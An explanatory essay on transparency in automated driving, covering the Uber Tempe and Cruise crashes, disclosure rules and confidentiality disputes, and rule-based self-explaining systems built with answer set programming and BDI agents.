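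Another reply is to rank the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues put keeping clear of pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above observing the speed limit. This helps when a car has to cross a line to avoid someone. But a ranking settles conflicts between rules, and the car at the stop sign doesn't know whether one rule's condition is true. Alves and Schwammberger also doubt that a single ranking could work everywhere, and expect priorities to depend on the situation. Someone would then have to define the situations, and those definitions are likely to be vague too.

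The remaining option is to leave the judgement to people. Sartor and colleagues want automated cars to be held to the same duty of care as human drivers, so a court could ask whether a careful driver would have accepted the gap. A court can consider facts that no rule anticipated, but only months later, and the car has to act at the junction. A remote assistant could decide in time, but might make the kind of mistake that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. The most workable arrangement is probably for a regulator to set a cautious number in advance, which a court can criticise afterwards. Some of the law would then fall outside the proof, which is acceptable if the developer is open about it.

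### Machine-readable traffic law in industry

In 2026 two companies proposed to do this commercially. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, reports that Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies have demonstrated a system together. The system turns traffic legislation into machine-readable rules and continuously checks the vehicle's behaviour against them. The rules run on RDFox, Oxford Semantic Technologies' reasoning engine, which derives new facts from stored facts and if-then rules, much as Prolog does.

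According to Larkin's companion article, *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement* (2026), the companies present this as an addition to machine learning. Sartor and Wyner propose a similar division of labour, in which learned software suggests an action and a logical component checks whether it is legal. The design is plausible because it is a runtime monitor with traffic law as its specification. Its records could also help explain decisions.

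The evidence for it is thin so far. No technical paper seems to give the rules, the test cases or the error rates, and Larkin's article is trade press coverage that relies on the companies' account. Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues for this kind of approach in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* (2026), but he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies and so has an interest in its success.

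The main selling point in Larkin's account is "deterministic evidence" of why a vehicle made each decision. Deterministic means that the same inputs always give the same answer. The safe-gap file is also deterministic, but it would approve the icy gap every time. To assess the system, a regulator would need to know what number it uses for a safe gap, who chose that number, and what the car does when its sensors can't detect whether the road is icy.

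## What transparency means, and to whom it is owed

People use "transparency" to mean three things. An engineer may mean a mechanism she can read, such as a list of rules. A crash investigator usually wants a record of what the car detected and did. Journalists and the public want the company to disclose what it knows, as does a regulator who asks what gap the company considers safe.

A company can provide any one of these without the others. It could publish every weight in a neural network, and nobody would be able to tell from them when the car gives way. Its software could use only readable rules but keep no log of which rule it applied at a given moment. Or the company could keep a complete log and not share it with anyone.

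### Mechanisms that people can read

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised a common view in the institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and being able to inspect its internals as well gives people more ways to check it. Logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, though less widely used. Each logical statement has a precise meaning, so a reader can examine it and look for statements that contradict it, whereas reading a neural network's weights explains very little.

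Muehlhauser doubted that logic-based systems would remain more transparent than Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) at large scale. A program with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but he asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. The Bayes net might even have an advantage, because one can query what it "believes" about something, which isn't always possible with a logic-based system.

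A Bayes net is easy to question only if its nodes stand for things people recognise. Muehlhauser acknowledges that one with hundreds of unrecognisable nodes may be no clearer than a large neural network. Engineers can also question some logic-based systems, for example by looking up a BDI agent's stored beliefs.

Michael Fisher, who helped develop the agents described earlier, replied in a 2014 interview with MIRI that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that methods of proof scale badly, which was why he kept the agent small. He hoped that a symbolic language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

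This is sensible engineering advice, but it only partly answers the question, because an engineer can read every rule without knowing what the rules do together. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs that might interact, and 100,000 rules form about five billion. The satellite agent was small and had readable plans, but it took a model checker to find that the agent could try to move to two positions at once. If proof stops working at some size, engineers also lose their best way of finding out what the rules do in combination.

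One hundred rules would also probably be too few for driving. RoTRA used 313 for the Highway Code alone and left words such as "considerate" undefined. Fisher's agent stays small because separate modules produce possible plans and the agent chooses between them. Someone reading the agent's rules could learn why it chose one plan over another, but not why the modules never produced a third. That may be acceptable for deciding when to join a platoon. At a junction, though, it may matter most whether the car detected the van at all, and the agent's rules can't show that.

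### The log of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
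|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
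| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and the car holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her movements correctly. It normally used an object's earlier positions to work out where it was going, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification. It also treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software kept reclassifying her and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

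Uber had deliberately introduced the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms and the company didn't want the car to brake violently unnecessarily. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would warn the operator and slow down gradually. The car's drop from 45 to 43 mph before the delay was for a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

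A log this detailed lets an investigator work out what else could have happened. The recorded speeds show that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before it hit her. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it could have stopped if it had predicted her path correctly. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only 22 metres left and could no longer stop. But if it had started braking then at up to 7 m/s², with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39.

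In its final report, the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its software's limitations. It found that Uber had made the tests more dangerous by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Investigators with only the damaged car and a video of the road would have known that the car failed to brake in time, but they could easily have blamed the sensors.

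It is unclear from the log whether the car began its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. The evidence about the operator came from a camera inside the car and from her phone records, which showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

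Investigators also depended on Uber for the data. The company gave them a summary and, when they asked, a playback of the sensor information, from which they built their timeline. Uber itself ran the simulation suggesting that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

A 2019 crash in Florida shows how this dependence can go wrong. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it lacked important data from the car. Their expert then recovered the data from a chip, and Tesla later said in court that it did have the data.

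The Tempe log was useful partly because Uber's software had readable intermediate steps, such as classifying an object and predicting its path. An end-to-end network may never explicitly classify an object. Even if its developers saved every number it computes, they could still need much more analysis to produce a table like the one above.

### What Cruise left out

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

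Cruise had video of all this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video without describing it. Connection problems disrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

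California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case as long as the company kept to the terms. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of General Motors' size. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

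Cruise already knew what had happened, so a better recorder would not have helped. A duty to hand over the complete video would have been more useful, but might not have been enough. A regulator who sees a car hit someone and stop has little reason to keep watching in case it moves again, so a company that knows it did should point this out.

### What each audience can demand

A passenger and a crash investigator need different information. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the people who want explanations into end users (including passengers and pedestrians), technical staff, and regulators and insurers. It also describes the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. Investigators have to rely heavily on information from the car about what it observed and the rules it acted on.

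IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, turns this idea into a set of scales. It rates an autonomous system from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, including users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. For users, the levels are roughly:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information, with examples of how the system behaves |
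| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs |

Separate scores are useful because a car might keep excellent logs for investigators and explain nothing to its passengers. But the standard rates only what the system can provide, so a company whose car scores well for investigators could still mislead them, as Cruise did.

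**Investigators.** UN Regulation 157 sets binding rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while a person stays ready to take over. The car must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, among other events. Each entry gives the time to within a second and, where appropriate, the reason.

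That is enough to establish whether the person or the software was driving, which matters a great deal for liability. In Tempe, a recorder of this kind could have shown that Uber's software was on and that the operator took over at about the time of the crash, but not the changing classifications that investigators found in Uber's log. The European Union also requires new cars to have event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Authorities can use the data for accident research, but it describes the car's movements and not the reasons for them. Investigators can get a log like Uber's only if the developer kept one.

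**Regulators.** American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA can ask questions afterwards, and under an order it issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. They don't always do so promptly. In October 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that developers be required to submit a safety self-assessment, then voluntary, before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate it.

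European authorities check more before a car goes on the road. EU rules require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to get approval in advance and to report safety problems to the authorities once the vehicles are in use. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving, whose text a UN working party endorsed in January 2026, takes a similar approach, relying on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service.

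Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the strongest penalties for hiding information. A company responsible for an authorised self-driving vehicle commits an offence if it gives regulators false information relevant to safety or withholds information it must provide. The person it nominates to take responsibility for that information can also face prosecution. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in an incident connected with the misinformation.

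Leaving the dragging out of a report, as Cruise did, looks like the basic offence. The more serious offence covers a company that conceals a danger which later hurts someone. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these provisions.

None of these rules gives a passenger a general right to ask why the car braked. The EU's data-protection rules on explaining automated decisions cover decisions made about people using their personal data, and braking for a van is hardly such a decision. Omeiza and colleagues argue that self-driving cars should not be exempt from these rules, since the cars can collect personal data such as a passenger's regular routes. The EU's AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law.

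**The public.** Americans can often find out more about crashes than Europeans can, even though US regulators check less in advance. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, blacking out any parts it accepts as confidential. The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies because they don't include the number of miles each fleet drove. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the agency complaining of "dangerous gaps" in its safety data and of misleading statistics from Tesla.

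The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in April 2026. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW won't tell the public how it concluded that the system was safe. RDW says it did its own extensive tests on tracks and public roads, but it has not specified how it measured safety. The British law requires the government to publish annual reports on how authorised vehicles perform, which could be a reasonable middle course if the reports are detailed enough.

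### The case for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (9 March 2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold data about eight crashes. It argued that publication would help competitors by revealing how its software works and what it can do, what data its cars capture and transmit, and how the company investigates incidents.

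The request was part of an inquiry into how FSD performs when glare, dust or other conditions obscure its cameras. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

The competitive argument is strong for source code, network weights and details of how a company tests its cars, since a rival could copy them. It is weaker for basic facts about a crash. When The Washington Post sued to obtain such records, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. Teslarati adds that competitors could calculate how many crashes occurred with each software release. Buyers and other road users would most like to know these same things.

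The newspaper's lawyers replied that Tesla owners can already see which software and hardware versions their cars have. But a federal judge ruled that the versions and the written accounts of crashes were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, would cause such harm.

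In a separate case about Tesla records, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the court required proof that information had been "officially disclosed", not just that people already knew it. These rulings don't settle whether the secrecy is justified, because the exemption Tesla relied on protects confidential commercial information without requiring a judge to weigh the company's losses against the public's interest in safety.

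Tesla's later conduct weakens its case. For almost a year it was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative it filed, while Waymo, Zoox and others gave detailed accounts. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives for its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that many of the crashes were clearly other drivers' fault, including several in which another driver rear-ended a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator had taken control and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. The redactions had made Tesla look worse than the facts did, and had hidden a problem with its remote operators.

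A better argument for secrecy is that people are more candid in private. Engineers who expect to see their internal investigation in a newspaper may write less down, and everyone would then learn less from crashes. To encourage candor, NASA lets American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially. But it removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports, so other pilots can still learn from them.

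Companies can also argue that the public doesn't need the information as long as a regulator has it. That argument holds only if the regulator receives everything, which didn't happen with Cruise, and if the public can judge the regulator's work. The Dutch regulator, RDW, may have tested Tesla's FSD thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell, and RDW has urged other EU countries to accept the system.

The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab raises the same problem. The car has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla certified that it met every applicable safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day the service launched in Austin, partly to learn how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

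NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One concerned a rule that a foot control must operate the brakes. Tesla replied, but its public response was a single sentence stating that the whole file was confidential business information (Rivers 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla's view of which safety standards apply to a car without pedals is a legal argument about public law, so competitors would seem to gain little from reading it, though other parts of the file may well contain trade secrets, such as test data.

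A reasonable rule would let companies keep their code, network weights and detailed engineering data private, but require them to publish what happened in each serious crash, which software version the car was running, and whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The version matters because updates can introduce faults, such as Waymo's school-bus fault, and nobody could detect that pattern from crash reports that omit the version.

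*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on came to a complete stop in live freeway lanes. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. The software may have stopped the cars because the drivers were unresponsive, as driver-assistance systems often do. Or it may have stopped them for no good reason, which would put other owners in danger. Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the operating conditions in both crash reports, so the public, including other Tesla owners, can't tell which happened.

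## Vehicles that answer why from explicit rules

A passenger whose car stops for no visible reason wants to know why without having to wait for an investigation. A self-explanation must come from the system and draw on its own record or reasoning.

A log alone does not meet this definition. Uber's log of the Tempe crash recorded the changing classifications, but federal investigators had to work out why they mattered. A self-explaining car would have to identify the events that mattered and connect them to its decision without an outside analyst's help.

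In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) go further and call for systems that can answer questions about their past, current and future behaviour while they run. They distinguish this from rationalisation. A system can also rationalise its own decisions, so there is a separate requirement that its explanations be faithful to how it made them. This is easier to meet when the system decides by explicit rules, because the steps to the decision can also serve as the explanation.

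### A car waiting at a green light

Suppose the light has turned green, but someone is still on the crossing, so the car waits. Answer set programming (ASP), a way of programming with logical rules, can express this in three rules and two facts:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `go :- green, not exception.` | By default, the car goes if the light is green, unless there is an exception. |
| `exception :- on_crossing(X).` | There is an exception if anyone is on the crossing. |
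| `wait :- not go.` | The car waits if it does not go. |
| `green.` | The light is green. |
| `on_crossing(p1).` | A person, labelled p1, is on the crossing. |

As in Prolog, "not" means that the program cannot derive something. The program's conclusions form an answer set. To check whether a candidate set of statements is an answer set, we delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, drop the remaining "not" conditions, and derive everything that follows. The candidate is an answer set if the result matches it exactly.

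Here the candidate is {green, on_crossing(p1), exception, wait}. It contains "exception", so the first rule is removed. It doesn't contain "go", so the third rule becomes "wait". The remaining rules and facts produce exactly the four statements in the candidate. No other set passes the test, so the car waits.

The answer to "why did you wait?" is the derivation, read from the conclusion down:

- The car waits because the program cannot derive "go".
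  - It cannot derive "go" because there is an exception.
    - There is an exception because p1 is on the crossing.

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program called s(CASP) automatically generates justification trees for its answers. The program works backwards from a question through the rules, so the tree contains only what the answer needs and any general constraints the program has to satisfy. Most answer set programming (ASP) systems first replace each variable with all its possible values and then compute whole answer sets, which makes explanations unwieldy. For a small puzzle about which days of the week a man goes to the opera, a standard system returned 64 answer sets and s(CASP) returned one.

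"Why did you not go?" requires an explanation of a failure. The program can derive "go" only if the light is green and there is no exception, so "go" fails if either condition fails. From the original rule, s(CASP) generates two "dual" rules that spell this out:

- `not go :- not green.`
- `not go :- green, exception.`

The first rule does not apply because the light is green. The second does, so the answer is that the light was green but p1 was on the crossing. This is nearly the same as the answer to the first question only because the program defines waiting as not going. If the car could also wait for a passenger to board, the two answers could differ.

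Changing one fact gives a counterfactual. Without `on_crossing(p1)`, the program can't derive an exception, so it derives "go". The car can therefore report that it would have gone if p1 had not been there. If the light had been red instead, it would still have waited.

If two people, p1 and p2, are on the crossing, removing p1 changes nothing, because p2 is enough to keep the car waiting. Yet s(CASP) can stop at the first justification it finds, so the car might report only p1. That explanation would be faithful, since the derivation did use p1, but a passenger who watched p1 reach the kerb would expect the car to move. In Arias and colleagues' example of a patient choosing eye treatment, the program also has two grounds for ruling out laser surgery and prints only one. It could print every justification, though the search would take longer.

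### Rules for a whole car

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) used s(CASP) to make a car's driving decisions. Neural networks are supposed to turn each camera image into facts, such as the car's lane, the state of the lights and the predicted paths of other road users. The navigation system adds a short-term aim, such as turning right. The program selects an action by combining default rules with exceptions that block unsafe choices. At the time of the paper, the catalogue had 35 rules.

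The answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded, as in the example of a car that waits for pedestrians before turning right. By default, the car turns if it intends to enter the right lane, but an exception blocks the turn if its predicted path crosses someone else's. A separate braking rule, as printed, requires only that the car intends to enter the right lane and has reached the junction. Answering from these rules, the car would mention the pedestrians if asked "why did you not turn?" but not if asked "why did you brake?".

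Kothawade and colleagues tested the rules on scenarios of their own and on frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. People had labelled the objects in those frames by hand, so the tests did not include errors by a perception network. The program took an average of 413 milliseconds per frame in city scenes and 106 on a campus. The researchers planned for one decision a second, with half a second for perception and half for the rules. Six of the 24 frames with published times took longer than the half second allotted to the rules. The tests ran on a laptop processor, so speed is probably not a lasting problem.

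They also report correct decisions in every case they tried where a learned system had failed, but don't say how many cases they tried. They left tests in a driving simulator and on a real car for future work, and did not test whether anyone understood the explanations. Their claim that the decisions will always be correct depends on the large assumption that the rules and inputs are correct.

They also suggest using the rules to check a learned planner's decisions. This fits current practice better, but it limits what the tree explains. If the rules block an action, the tree shows the actual reason for the block. If they permit the action, it shows only why the action was permitted. A neural network might wait at the green light because of the car in front, while the rules permit waiting because of p1, so presenting the rules' reason as the network's would be a rationalisation.

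### Inferring a pedestrian who is out of sight

If p1 walks behind a van stopped on the crossing, the camera no longer detects her, so `on_crossing(p1)` is removed from the facts and the program derives "go". The car has to infer that she is still there in order to keep waiting.

This takes abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, built a system in ASP that does this for each frame of a video:

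1. A neural network detects the objects in the frame and draws a box around each.
2. The system predicts where each object it was already tracking should now be.
3. ASP rules match the detections to the tracked objects, favouring pairs whose boxes overlap most.
4. If a tracked object has no match, the rules look for an event that would explain its absence. It may have left the camera's view, gone behind something else, or still be visible but missed by the detector.

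The rules let the system conclude that one object has "gone behind" another only if their predicted boxes overlap in the right way. In one example, a turning car hides another car at frame 179. The system infers this, predicts that the hidden car will reappear at frame 202, and can warn if that car is likely to come out in front of the vehicle. An engineer could add a rule to the green-light program that treats a hidden pedestrian as still on the crossing. The answer to "why did you wait?" would then be that pedestrian p1 had gone behind the van and had not come out.

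Suchan and colleagues tested the system on KITTI and on general videos of moving people and vehicles. An expanded version of the paper, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), gives these results for KITTI:

| | Cars, without abduction | Cars, with abduction | Pedestrians, without abduction | Pedestrians, with abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 45.7% | 50.5% | 28.7% | 32.6% |
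| Missed objects | 11,182 | 10,439 | 6,119 | 5,477 |
| Confused identities | 1,097 | 165 | 539 | 115 |
| False detections | 785 | 1,311 | 1,261 | 1,899 |

The accuracy score combines the three kinds of error below it. Abduction greatly reduced how often the system confused one object with another, as expected from a method that keeps track of hidden objects. But false detections of pedestrians rose by about half. Some of these may have been real people, because a badly placed box also counts as a false detection. The tests measured tracking and speed, but not whether the inferred events were correct or made useful explanations.

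The system processed KITTI video in real time, at about 34 frames a second. In artificial scenes with 100 objects, it needed four seconds per frame, which is far too long for a car in a crowded street.

### A pedestrian who is not there

If the crossing is empty but perception mistakes a reflection on the wet road for a person, the program receives the same facts as before, derives the same decision and produces the same tree. The car then reports that it waited because someone was on the crossing.

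This explanation is faithful, because the report of a person did produce the decision, but it is false about the road. The two properties can come apart in either direction. In the table below, the car always gives that explanation, but in half the cases a brake fault is what actually held it still:

| What kept the car still | Who was on the crossing | Is the explanation faithful? | Is it right about the road? |
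|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a person | A person | Yes | Yes |
| A report of a person | Nobody | Yes | No |
| A brake fault | A person | No | Yes |
| A brake fault | Nobody | No | No |

A false statement about the road can still meet the definition of self-explanation, because the definition concerns how the system reached its decision, not the state of the road. But a person who wasn't there can't have made the car wait, so a designer should prefer the wording "I waited because perception reported someone on the crossing", which is both faithful and true.

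The faithful answer is also useful. A passenger who sees that the crossing is empty learns that the perception system failed, and an engineer knows where to look. But when the brake fault coincides with a real pedestrian, everything the passenger can see supports the explanation, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault.

Failing to detect a real pedestrian is more dangerous than detecting one who isn't there. If perception fails to report pedestrian p1, the program derives "go", and the faithful answer to why the car went is that the light was green and the program had no evidence of an exception. "The crossing was clear" would be a stronger claim, and it would be false because p1 was there.

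ASP can also require evidence that the crossing is clear. In s(CASP), a minus sign marks something that the program has positive grounds to consider false. The first rule would become

`go :- green, -occupied.`

where perception supplies `-occupied` only after it has checked the whole crossing and found nobody. If a parked lorry blocks the view, a car with the original rule goes and a car with this one waits. The second car will sometimes wait unnecessarily, and it can still go wrong if perception wrongly reports that the crossing is empty. But a blocked view no longer counts as a clear road.

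### Putting the question to an agent

The BDI agents described earlier store their reasons as data, which should make them easy to question. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observe in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* that people often cite this as a reason to use such agents, but that few researchers had studied how to produce the explanations. Koeman and colleagues built a prototype for GWENDOLEN, the language used to program the platoon agent.

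The prototype records events as the agent runs, such as when it selects a plan or finds that a plan's conditions are true. This record is too detailed to be an explanation. In one example, the printed extract has seven entries for a robot adopting the goal of holding some rubble. To answer a question, the prototype works back through the record and keeps only the directly connected events. An agent may work on several tasks at once, so each task has a number that prevents the prototype from mixing up the reasons for different tasks.

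The explanation would be that the agent waited at the green light because its selected plan included waiting. It selected that plan because it had the goal of crossing the junction and believed someone was on the crossing. The explanation normally stops at the choice of plan, but the user can click on a belief to ask where it came from.

Users can ask why the agent did something, believed something or had a goal, but Koeman and colleagues left "why not?" questions for later. They tried the prototype on tutorial programs and on an agent that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The drone agent's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to the experts who operate it, but nobody had yet asked the experts themselves.

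"Why not?" questions matter because a "why?" question usually implies one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the researcher Hilton's view that every "why?" question has an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why the car took road A wants to know why it did not take another route. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that explaining both options in full gives a longer and less relevant answer than explaining the difference between them.

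Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, turns this idea into a procedure. It arranges the agent's goals and plans in a tree, finds the point where the chosen action and the alternative part ways, and removes reasons that apply equally to both. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation contains six items:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
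- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- A colleague with a coffee machine was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two reasons remain in the explanation, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive questions like this one made explanations significantly shorter.

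The method depends on knowing which alternative the person has in mind. "Why did you wait rather than go?" and "why did you wait rather than creep forward?" may need different answers. If the person doesn't specify one, Winikoff's procedure combines the answers for every valid alternative, which makes the explanation longer again.

### Explanations from a model of the car

Many vehicles have no stored beliefs or ASP rules. Blumreiter and colleagues propose adding a separate layer that explains an existing system in four stages: monitor, analyse, build and explain. At the green light, the stages would work like this:

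1. **Monitor.** The layer records the state of the light, the detected objects and the commands to the brakes.
2. **Analyse.** It detects that an explanation is needed, either because the passenger asks or because standing still at a green light is unusual.
3. **Build.** It uses an "explanation model", which connects events to the system's reactions, to find what led to the wait.
4. **Explain.** It puts the result into a form that suits the recipient, such as a sentence for the passenger or variable values for an engineer.

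Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to stop before roadworks even though the lane ahead looks free. The explanation is that other cars are coming through the narrow section and that an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. The driver can then ask why that vehicle has priority. They sketched two ways to build such explanations, from a hand-made tree of causes or from executable descriptions of how the system should behave, but ran no experiment.

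Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, suggest extracting an explanation model from a model that engineers have already used for verification. They start with a simplified timed automaton for a car turning at a junction. The extraction links each action in the automaton to the conditions that must hold before it. For example, the car abandons its turn if it detects a possible collision or if a vehicle with higher priority arrives.

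They then adapt the result for a passenger by removing internal actions, such as updating a counter, and keeping only starting and abandoning the turn. Abandoning the turn answers the question "why are we not going?". They also translate technical conditions into ordinary language, describing a priority value above a certain threshold as an emergency vehicle with right of way. They worked through this one example by hand and have not implemented the method.

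The approach saves work, but the explanation comes from a model of the car's behaviour rather than from the software that makes the decisions. Schwammberger and Klös assume that this model is complete and accurate. If programmers later change the software but not the model, the car may give the wrong reason for waiting.

A small error in Suchan and colleagues' paper shows that a program's published description can differ from its code. The printed rule for predicting where a hidden car will reappear adds the car's sideways movement to both its horizontal and its vertical position. But in the printed result the car moves 107 units across and only 24 down, so the software evidently used a different rule. An explanation generated from the printed rule would have misdescribed the calculation. Deriving explanations from the running code, as s(CASP) and the agent prototype do, avoids this problem.

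### Where the reasons stop

In the green-light program, `on_crossing(p1)` is a fact, so the tree ends there. If someone asks Koeman and colleagues' agent why it believes what its sensors reported, its final answer is "percept". Neither system can explain why a neural network classified a patch of the image as a person. This gap is serious because misclassification was one of the main errors in the Tempe crash.

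Engineers can design explanations that trace a decision further back. Kothawade and colleagues give the example of a camera that misreads a 35 mph sign as 85. Their program compares the detected limit with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and uses the lower figure, so an explanation could mention the discrepancy.

In *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for objects. It combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into one list, and records which sensors supplied each item and how it resolved conflicts. In tests on two public driving datasets, fewer than 1% of the entries were redundant, and about 98% of the objects' attributes were consistent across sources.

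With such a record, a car could explain that the camera reported a person on the crossing but the lidar found nothing there. That would be much more useful to an engineer investigating the false detection, although it would still be unknown why the camera network made the mistake. Liu and colleagues then use a language model to reason about the list, so the final step is no longer derived from explicit rules.

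Length is the other practical limit. Kothawade and colleagues print part of the tree for a single lane change, and it runs to more than a dozen lines, with internal names such as "neg_lane_clear" and a last line about the absence of any object whose class is "not equal" to bicycle, bike, car or pedestrian. A passenger would only need to hear that the car moved left to merge and had found no obstacle in that lane. Winikoff found some evidence that a full explanation can be worse than none.

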